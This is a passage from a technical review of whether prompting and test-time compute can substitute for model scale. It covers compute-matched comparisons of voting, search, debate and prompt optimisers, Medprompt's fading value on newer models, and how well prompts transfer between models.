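The small model with search matched the large one with voting using an eighth of the compute, though search also improved the large model's results. The saving may be smaller, because the compute figures seem to leave out the 34-billion-parameter model that rated the solutions in every row. The figures match about 280 to 330 tokens per solution for the solving model alone. If the rating model processes each solution once, including it reduces the saving from about eightfold to about threefold. Wu and colleagues' more general finding, that the 7-billion-parameter model needs about half as much compute as the larger one for similar accuracy, would no longer hold for methods that use the rating model.

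Later work reports larger gains. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems and the 2024 AIME competition. The researchers chose the best way for the small model to use run-time compute, while the large one wrote a single chain of thought. Small models in the study reduced total compute, including pre-training, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. As in the prompt comparisons, the large model was not tested with the method that helped the small one.

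### Choosing model size and attempts together

Snell's and Wu's teams took trained models as given. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* asks which model a developer should train when users will run it several times on each problem. It adds a fourth term to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

Here k is the number of attempts, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. The developer has one budget for training, 6ND, and another for running the model, 2Nk. A smaller model can therefore have both more training tokens and more attempts. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

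a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b + g·G/k^g

Without the last term, this is the condition for the ordinary Chinchilla split. The last term accounts for a larger model allowing fewer attempts with the same compute, so the best model is smaller than under the Chinchilla rule.

The researchers fitted the formula to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters and tested them on eight simple tasks. With equal budgets for training and running, a heavily overtrained small model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on every task. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9% with about 27 attempts, compared with 27.3% for a model with 455 million parameters and about two attempts. The advantage remained after further training on the tasks but sometimes shrank. On one version of a science test, it fell to 9.2 percentage points (66.8%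 against 57.6%).

The score gives credit if any attempt is right, so this result supports replacing model size with run-time compute less strongly than it seems to. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in 27 attempts. A user benefits only if something can recognise the correct attempt, such as a test for a computer program or a proof checker. If a vote decides the answer, the correct one could lose every time. The scoring rule may be why the formula favours such small models, while Wu and colleagues found that larger budgets call for larger ones. All the models were also tiny by current standards.

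Whether extra attempts help or hurt can depend on the quality of the checker. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which a judge picks one of several attempts. With a perfect judge that always picks the attempt it scores highest, doubling the number of attempts eventually cuts the error to a quarter. With a poor judge, the error falls at first and then rises, because more attempts give the judge more chances to pick an answer that only looks good. Halder and Pehlevan also found a best number of attempts, beyond which results got worse, when language models judged other models' answers to school mathematics problems. In their mathematical model, the advantage of extra attempts over extra training data shrank as the task got harder, in line with Snell and colleagues' results.

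### Elaborate prompts against simple repetition

These experiments all compare different models. To test whether a prompting method improves results beyond what its extra compute alone would, researchers can compare it with a simpler method on the same model, using equal compute. The simpler method is usually self-consistency, which takes a vote among the answers from several ordinary chains of thought.

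*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared several popular reasoning methods with compute held fixed. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In Reflexion, a model criticises its last attempt before trying again. Other methods ask the model to plan first, to break the question into easier ones, or to use its earlier answers as hints. Many of these methods had beaten a single chain of thought in the papers that introduced them, but they had also used far more text.

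Wang and colleagues allowed each method about 20 calls to the model, or 10,000 tokens, per question. Self-consistency took 20 independent samples. Debate ran six copies of the model for three rounds, for a total of 18 calls, and Reflexion used 19 calls for ten attempts and nine reflections. The tests covered mathematics, common sense and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

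With equal compute, self-consistency regularly beat debate and Reflexion on every dataset except HotpotQA, where it did about as well. Asking for a plan first, combined with voting, beat ordinary self-consistency on HotpotQA, but most of the elaborate methods' advantage had come from using more compute.

Debate can waste extra compute. In the first round, six copies answer independently, as in self-consistency. In later rounds, the copies read the earlier answers, and Wang and colleagues found that their answers became less varied. If most copies start with the same mistake, the others may adopt it. In self-consistency, every sample is independent, so each adds new evidence about which answer the model favours.

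An important exception was tree of thoughts, in which a program has the model propose partial solutions, rate them, and continue from the best. Wang and colleagues tested it on a game of combining four numbers to make 24. With GPT-3.5, it did much worse than self-consistency. With GPT-4, it did much better than the simpler methods even at equal budgets, because they soon stopped improving. An elaborate method can therefore improve results by more than its extra compute explains, but here it needed a stronger model to do so.

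*Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) extended the comparison to eight prompting strategies, six models and six benchmarks, and used majority voting throughout. Complicated prompts often did better with few samples, but simple chain of thought overtook them as the number of samples grew.

A made-up example shows how a prompt can be better for one attempt and worse for many. Suppose a test has two questions, each with a single tempting wrong answer. The percentages are the chances of a correct answer on one attempt:

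| Prompt | Question A | Question B | Average score, one attempt | Score with many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate | 95% | 45% | 70% | 50% |
| Simple | 65% | 60% | 62.5% | 100% |

The elaborate prompt has the higher average because it is nearly always right on A. But voting would get A right with either prompt, and on B the elaborate prompt makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one. A developer who chooses a prompt by its score on one attempt may therefore choose the worse prompt for voting.

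### Gains that need no extra tokens

Some improvements to a prompt add almost no compute, such as naming the columns of a table, stating the answer format or replacing one sentence with another of the same length. Their gains therefore remain in any comparison at fixed compute.

Searches for a better step-by-step instruction give a rough idea of how much wording alone contributes. If the original and optimised instructions led to reasoning of similar length, wording accounts for 8.4 of the 46.2 points that PaLM 2-L gained on school mathematics problems, and for 2.3 of InstructGPT's 32.6. Most of the gain came from getting the model to reason at all, which takes extra tokens.

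Wording can matter much more on other tasks. Dumitrescu and colleagues optimised the instructions in fixed programs that call GPT-4.1 Mini, so a better score could not come from added steps. On HotpotQA, the score rose from 34.3% to 68.5%. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, it rose only from 48.4% to 50.8%. Token use was not strictly fixed, because the optimised instructions may have made the model read or write more text, but it is hard to explain a doubled score by compute alone.

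Small gains of this kind are hard to distinguish from noise. Dumitrescu and colleagues ran each prompt five times on the 2025 AIME competition and still got wide margins of error, such as 40.7% to 50.7% for one of GEPA's prompts. A developer who ran two equally good prompts once each could easily see their scores differ by several points.

When a server can cache the solved examples in a prompt, it avoids most of the compute needed to process them, so most of their benefit remains. When the examples change with every question, a fair comparison has to count all of that compute. A chain of thought always has to be generated anew, so its gain remains only if reasoning is a better use of the compute than the alternatives, such as a short answer from a larger model.

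### How wording affects the use of compute

Someone who thinks prompts matter in their own right can accept this accounting and still argue that the compute has to go to something useful. For an ordinary model, what it writes before answering matters as well as how much it writes. Models that wrote a row of dots first, for example, scored about the same as with a plain prompt. Wu and colleagues do cite studies in which meaningless filler tokens helped, though one of those studies trained its models to use them.

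Extra text can also make results worse, as it did when models without special training wrote their own questions about medical records. Wang and colleagues similarly found that debate and Reflexion could perform worse with a larger budget.

Wording also affects how much a user gains from more compute. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a new prompt raises the chance of the right one from 45% to 55%. On a single attempt, the gain is 10 percentage points. With a majority vote over 21 independent attempts, the chance of a correct result rises from about 32% to about 68%, a gain of 36 points. As the number of attempts increases further, that chance approaches 0 with the old prompt and 100% with the new one. In such cases the gain from better wording grows with compute, so a comparison at a single small budget would understate it.

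The same division appears in models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. According to *How well does RL scale*, most of the first reasoning models' improvement over base models came from letting them think for longer. But they also did better than base models when both wrote the same number of tokens, so training had improved how they used each token. A prompt can produce some of the same improvement, but it adds less when the model has already learned to reason well without being told.

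## Whether prompt gains last as models grow and are replaced

Developers keep replacing their models, so a prompt is a lasting substitute for scale only if it also helps the next model. Early evidence was encouraging, because larger versions of GPT-3 and PaLM gained more from solved examples and chains of thought than smaller ones did. Many studies since 2024 have instead found that small or weak models gain the most.

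### How both results can be true

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a prompt multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by four, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1, so the prompt raises its odds to 4 and its score to 80%. Models with other starting scores would change like this:

| Score without the prompt | Score with it | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of errors removed |
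|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 | 248% | 13% |
| 20% | 50% | 30 | 150% | 38% |
| 50% | 80% | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 94% | 14 | 18% | 71% |
| 95% | 99% | 4 | 4% | 74% |

The gain in points is small for very weak models, largest for a model that starts at one third, and small again near 100%. As in the queens puzzle, the relative gain is largest for the weakest model and the share of errors removed is largest for the strongest. Two research teams using different measures could therefore disagree about which models benefit most, even if the prompt had the same effect on all of them.

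Early studies tested chain of thought on problems that were hard for every model of the time. For example, InstructGPT solved 10.4% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems without it, so even the best models had plenty of room to improve. Recent models solve most of those problems with no instructions, and the strongest ones have the least room to improve.

The same prompt can affect models differently. Small models in 2022 often couldn't write a useful chain of thought, so asking for one had no effect or made their answers worse. Many recent models have learned in post-training to reason before they answer, so asking them to do it adds little. Asking should help most with models that can reason but don't do it unprompted.

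### Small models and weak models

In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) reworded the prompts for 120 tasks in 26 ways, such as changing the vocabulary or the grammar, and tested five models on the results. The median gain was up to 5.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and up to 2.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version. But the largest model, Command R+ (104 billion parameters), was the most sensitive to wording and gained up to 6.3%.

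Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, had models write arguments for and against each possible answer and then choose the answer with the strongest case. On DiFair, a test of gender bias, this raised the smaller Llama 3 model's score from 22.2% to 58.6%, but the larger model's only from 78.1% to 79.2%. On a set of common-sense questions, it lowered both models' scores. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that a capable model that would otherwise answer correctly may switch to a wrong answer after arguing for it.

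A study from 2026 shows more clearly that the starting score can matter more than size. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, used small models as routers. A router reads each incoming question and either sends it to a system for law, finance or healthcare, or rejects it as unsafe or off-topic. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on valid questions and accuracy on questions the router should reject, so a model can't do well by rejecting everything. The table shows each model's score with a plain prompt and with the best of three alternatives:

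| Model | Parameters | Plain prompt | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Tiny | 7 billion | 54.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 billion | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 billion | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 93.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5 billion | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 94.6 | 95.7 |

Only the three models with the lowest starting scores made large gains, and two of them have 7 billion parameters. Granite improved most because it had been rejecting too many valid questions. With the plain prompt, it handled 99.8% of the unsuitable questions correctly but only 37.3% of the valid ones. With the best alternative prompt, it got 90.9% of the valid questions right, but its accuracy on unsuitable ones fell to 76.5%. Šléher and colleagues think Granite already had the subject knowledge but had trouble settling on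 one of the permitted labels. They ran each test once and didn't optimise prompts for any model above 9 billion parameters. The best of those larger models, Gemma 3 27B, scored 96.0 with the plain prompt, so it had little room to improve.

Dumitrescu and colleagues provide a comparison within one family on harder tasks. They had two Qwen3.5 models improve their own prompts for HotpotQA, for HoVer, which asks a model to check claims against several documents, and for the 2025 AIME mathematics competition:

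| Test | 9 billion, plain | 9 billion, optimised | 122 billion, plain | 122 billion, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.2% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 72.3% |
| HoVer | 36.9% | 57.1% | 45.4% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.0% | 72.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |

The smaller model gained more points on two of the tests, and the larger one gained more on HotpotQA, where they had started level. The smaller model with its optimised prompt beat the larger one with a plain prompt on both document tests, but not in mathematics. When both had optimised prompts, the larger model scored higher on all three tests. Each model wrote its own prompts, so some of the larger one's lead may come from writing better prompts. The larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only 10 billion parameters on each token, so it needs about as much compute per token as the smaller one.

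### Chess puzzles

Lesort and colleagues built a benchmark that leaves even good models plenty of room to improve. They took 1,118 chess puzzles from the website Lichess, gave half to the prompt optimisers for training and kept the other 559 for testing. Each puzzle requires one to five moves. The model receives each position as text, with a list of the legal moves, and solves the puzzle only if it gives every expected move. All the models started with the same prompt, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

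Six optimisers then tried to improve that prompt for eight models. BootstrapFewShot and BootstrapRandomSearch only add solved examples, while COPRO only rewrites the instruction. MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA can do both, and SIMBA and GEPA also learn from written feedback on mistakes. A stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposed the new wording for the optimisers that change instructions. The table shows average scores over three runs, with the tokens and cost for the plain prompt:

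| Model | Plain prompt | Best optimiser | Tokens written per move | Cost per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% | 12 | $0.07 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | none | $0.04 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | 15 | $0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 12 | $0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | 13 | $0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | 14 | $0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | no improvement | 1,529 | $1.92 |
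| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.7% | 8,227 | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.4% | not optimised | 944 | $9.16 |

Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved significantly. Flash Lite gained 7.6 points and overtook Luna and Muse Spark, which each cost about ten times as much per move before optimisation. This is better evidence for the first view than most cases where a small model beats a larger one, because the same optimisers were also tried on the more expensive models and did not improve them significantly. One optimiser lowered Luna's score to 23.2%.

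Switching to a stronger model still raised the score much more than optimising the prompt did. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55.4% with the plain prompt, and optimisation closed only about a quarter of the gap between Flash Lite and Flash. Flash cost 54 times as much per move, which many users wouldn't pay. But the optimiser that helped Flash Lite most used Flash to propose its instructions.

The other three gains were about two points each, or 10 to 11 puzzles. Lesort and colleagues didn't adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons. An optimiser changed the prompt in 43 combinations of model and method, and the results were significant in 14 of them. If the prompts had no effect, about two would be significant by chance, so most of the 14 are probably real. DeepSeek's gain is the least certain, because it was significant with only one optimiser.

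Luna and Muse Spark wrote long reasoning before each move, while none of the four models that improved did so with the plain prompt. This fits the idea that prompts add less to models that already reason. But GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also answered in a few tokens and made no clear gain, so models must fail to improve for other reasons too. The optimised prompts also made every model that improved more expensive to run, so the comparison doesn't hold compute fixed.

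Lesort and colleagues then tested whether better puzzle solving led to better play. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen each played 30 games of at most ten moves against the chess program Stockfish, from ten starting positions. The researchers measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. Flash Lite's average loss per move fell only from 56.0 to 52.7, and none of the three models improved significantly. Qwen lost by checkmate in 9 games instead of 14, and DeepSeek in 6 instead of 9, but these numbers are too small to show much. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a game don't contain a winning tactic, so a prompt that tells the model to look for one may help little.

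### Medprompt and its sequel

The best-documented case of a prompting method losing its value comes from medicine. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) introduced Medprompt, a method for answering multiple-choice questions with GPT-4. It has three parts:

1. A program finds the five training questions most similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt.
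2. Each of these comes with a chain of thought that GPT-4 wrote itself. The researchers kept only those that had reached the correct answer.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer.

On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five ordinary examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5%. Medprompt's chain of thought contributed 3.4 points, and its examples and vote contributed 2.2 each. The vote makes Medprompt partly a harness rather than only a prompt.

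A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tests with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. It added a Japanese medical licensing exam held after o1-preview's training data ended, so that the model couldn't have memorised the questions.

| Model and prompt | MedQA | Japanese exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, five examples | 81.4% | 87.3% |
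| GPT-4o, no examples | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| o1-preview, no examples | 96.0% | 98.2% |

On the Japanese exam, GPT-4o with no examples in its prompt matched the older GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, so one model upgrade gave the same gain as Medprompt. With a plain prompt, o1-preview scored higher than both, and on MedQA it also cost less than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

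Nori and colleagues also tested the parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview. Adding five examples lowered its MedQA score, and across all the tests examples either made no difference or lowered scores. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly. The vote still raised scores on every test, and so did telling the model to spend longer reasoning. So the part of Medprompt that lasted was mainly the part that uses more compute, as someone who holds the third view would expect.

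These tests may understate how much prompts could help o1-preview. Some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, so a model that scores 96% may have almost no room to improve. Medprompt also remained useful on a cheaper model. GPT-4o with Medprompt reached 92% accuracy on all 1,273 MedQA questions for roughly $50, while o1-preview with a vote over five runs reached 96% for roughly $500.

### Prompts that start to do harm

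A prompt can also make a newer model perform worse. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts for OpenAI models on GSM8K problems. One gave only the problem, one also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one added strict rules to use only the numbers given and no common sense.

The rules were meant to prevent mistakes like one that GPT-4o made on a problem about party bags. The host has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't come. The answer is 12 bags. When asked only to reason step by step, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave 9. With the rules, it got 12.

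On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88% with no instructions, 93% with step-by-step reasoning and 97% with the rules. On all 1,317 usable problems, GPT-5 scored 96.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 94.0% with the rules. Khan attributes the extra errors to GPT-5 following the rules too literally.

The evidence that the rules hurt GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that they helped GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave about 31 fewer correct answers with the rules, which is unlikely to be chance, while the rules' advantage over ordinary step-by-step reasoning on GPT-4o came from four problems. Khan also lists the newer model as a preview from October 2024, well before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model it was. On the same 100 problems, that model scored 97% with no instructions, the same as GPT-4o with the best prompt.

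Other model families have changed less. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on writing 218 Python functions. The benefit of elaborate prompts shrank or turned negative between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but Qwen2.5 still gained substantially from solved examples. Both Qwen models have 7 billion parameters, so a newer model of the same size may still benefit from such help. The results for Mistral were mixed, although its newer model was far larger, with 123 billion parameters. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

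Built-in reasoning can also hurt performance. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) tested models on six kinds of task that people do worse at when they deliberate. In three of them, chain of thought caused large drops, and o1-preview scored up to 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o. Users of older models can leave out the request for reasoning, but users of reasoning models can turn it off only if the developer provides a way.

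### Gains on newer models

Tasks chosen to leave room for improvement still produce large gains. Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested their optimiser on tasks from business software. In these tasks, the model works in a harness with tools, such as a calendar or a database of insurance claims. GPT-5 wrote the prompts for both models in the table:

| Task | GPT-4.1 Mini, plain | GPT-4.1 Mini, optimised | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, optimised |
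|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up insurance claims | 66.6% | 97.8% | 57.3% | 80.2% |
| Scheduling meetings | 51.4% | 71.1% | 44.0% | 85.9% |
| Directing customer enquiries | 79.8% | 76.3% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

With plain prompts, GPT-5 scored lower than the smaller and older GPT-4.1 Mini on all three tasks. Better prompts raised its scheduling score by 41.9 points, twice the gain for GPT-4.1 Mini. A more capable model can still fail if its prompt doesn't explain how a company wants the work done, and public training data is unlikely to contain that information.

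Another experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5 wrote scheduling prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini. When GPT-5 could see only the overall score, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 36.1% with the resulting prompt, worse than with the plain prompt. When GPT-5 could also examine individual failures, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 71.1%. For writing database queries, which GPT-5 had probably met often in training, seeing the failures changed the score by less than a point. Dumitrescu and colleagues work for UiPath, which sells business software of this kind, and they chose the tasks themselves.

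The gains are less clear in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (November 2026), which tested Yang and colleagues' prompt optimiser on three newer models reviewing software for security problems. On one set of 49 cases, GPT-5.5 rose from 61% to 67% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 37% to 45%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 slipped from 71% to 69%. On another set of 40, GPT-5.5 rose from 52% to 57% and the others hardly changed. None of these changes was statistically significant. Opus 4.7 started at only 18% on the smaller set, so a lack of room to improve can't explain the result. But with so few cases, a gain would have to be around 20 points to stand out from chance, so the test could easily have missed a useful improvement.

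In a clearer result from October, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on 500 competition mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727, so extra compute for reasoning can't explain the gain. Much of it seems to have come from the answer format. The new prompt told the model to give exact values instead of decimals and to write only the final answer after its reasoning, so answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched exactly. That is useful to anyone whose software has to read the answers, but it doesn't mean the model became better at mathematics.

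Many of the large gains still reported come from small models. In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised the 7-billion-parameter Gemma's score on six text classification tasks from 65.2% with hand-written prompts to 78.7%. They did not optimise prompts for any model above 11 billion parameters. Researchers often use small models because a prompt search can require thousands of runs, so the published results probably overstate how much prompts help frontier models.

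### Moving a prompt to another model

An old prompt is still useful after an upgrade if it works on the new model. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt they had found for each of seven models and tried it unchanged on the other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt for Jev, one of the weakest models, raised accuracy on all seven others. It brought DeepSeek's accuracy to 17.6%, above the 16.3% from the best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself. Flash Lite's prompt had produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered accuracy on five of the seven others.

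Other studies disagree about how well prompts transfer:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.4 percentage points when prompts moved between models on a test of whether one statement follows from another.
- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) describes moving prompts from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. They usually still helped, but less than on DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse than the prompt the optimiser had started with.
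- *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images. Prompts from three older models gave the newer Qwen3.5-4B average scores of 71.5% to 73.1%, compared with 75.0% for the prompt optimised on Qwen3.5-4B itself.
- *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) concerns creative writing. Prompts found on a model with 1.7 billion parameters produced 84% to 112% of the gains in variety and novelty that three other models got from their own prompts. Prompts moved from two larger models to the small one kept only 64% to 67% of the gain in variety.
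- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened few-shot prompts as far as possible. Most still worked on other models, but one that had been cut down for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on all five of the others.

The content of the prompt may explain part of this disagreement. Dumitrescu and colleagues tested two prompts on PUPA, a task in which a model must get help from an outside model without revealing private information. GEPA's prompt mixed the privacy instructions with advice on answering well, while their own optimiser's prompt stated the privacy rule separately. On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's prompt scored slightly higher, 93.0% to 91.4%. When they moved both prompts to Qwen3.5-9B, the one with the separate rule scored higher, 95.9% to 90.5%. A clear statement of what the task requires should help many models, but a prompt that makes up for one model's habits may not suit another.

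A prompt written for one model can also give another model most of the gain it would get from a new search. On HoVer, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 36.9% to 53.5% with the prompt Dumitrescu's team had written for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 57.1% when it optimised its own. A user who upgrades should therefore test the old prompt against a plain one before keeping it or running another search.

### When training takes over from the prompt

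Nori and colleagues write that advances in training "have begun to internalize the principles behind prompt engineering". Users once had to ask for a chain of thought, but many models now reason without being asked, and do it better. Supporters of scale can treat this as a victory, since it fits Sutton's bitter lesson.

The history also supports a different reading, in which people discovered a useful technique by prompting and developers then trained models to use it. The same kind of text can go into a prompt or be used to change a model's parameters. Medprompt's second step had GPT-4 write reasoning for each training question and kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer, for use in prompts. Nori and colleagues describe a training method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, that filters a model's reasoning in the same way but then fine-tunes the model on what is left.

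It is harder to show that training needed the prompts. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever leads to correct answers, so it might have produced step-by-step reasoning even if nobody had prompted models for it. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to trace where the idea came from. But the prompts came first and gave users part of the benefit about two years before o1-preview appeared.

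Experiments with base models suggest that some of the ability to reason is there before post-training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a few well-chosen tokens at the start of a base model's answer can get it to reason, with no further training. On three sets of mathematics problems, these cues worked better than openings found by GEPA, even though GEPA had access to which answers were correct and the search for cues did not. Post-training may make such cues unnecessary, but it must also do more than that, because the first reasoning models also beat base models that wrote just as many tokens.

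Scale probably affects how well a model can learn a technique, since Gai's team could train only part of a harness's gain into a small model. So even if new techniques first appear in prompts and harnesses, only a bigger model may be able to make full use of them without a prompt or harness.

Training a technique into a model also doesn't remove its running cost. Users of o1-preview no longer had to prompt for chain-of-thought reasoning, but they still paid $60 per million tokens for it, and every answer now used the extra compute.

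Some prompts contain information that a developer has no way to train into a general-purpose model. Training can teach the model to check a calendar for conflicts, but not which meetings a particular company allows its staff to move. Someone has to supply that information, and a prompt is usually the easiest way to do it, however large the model is.
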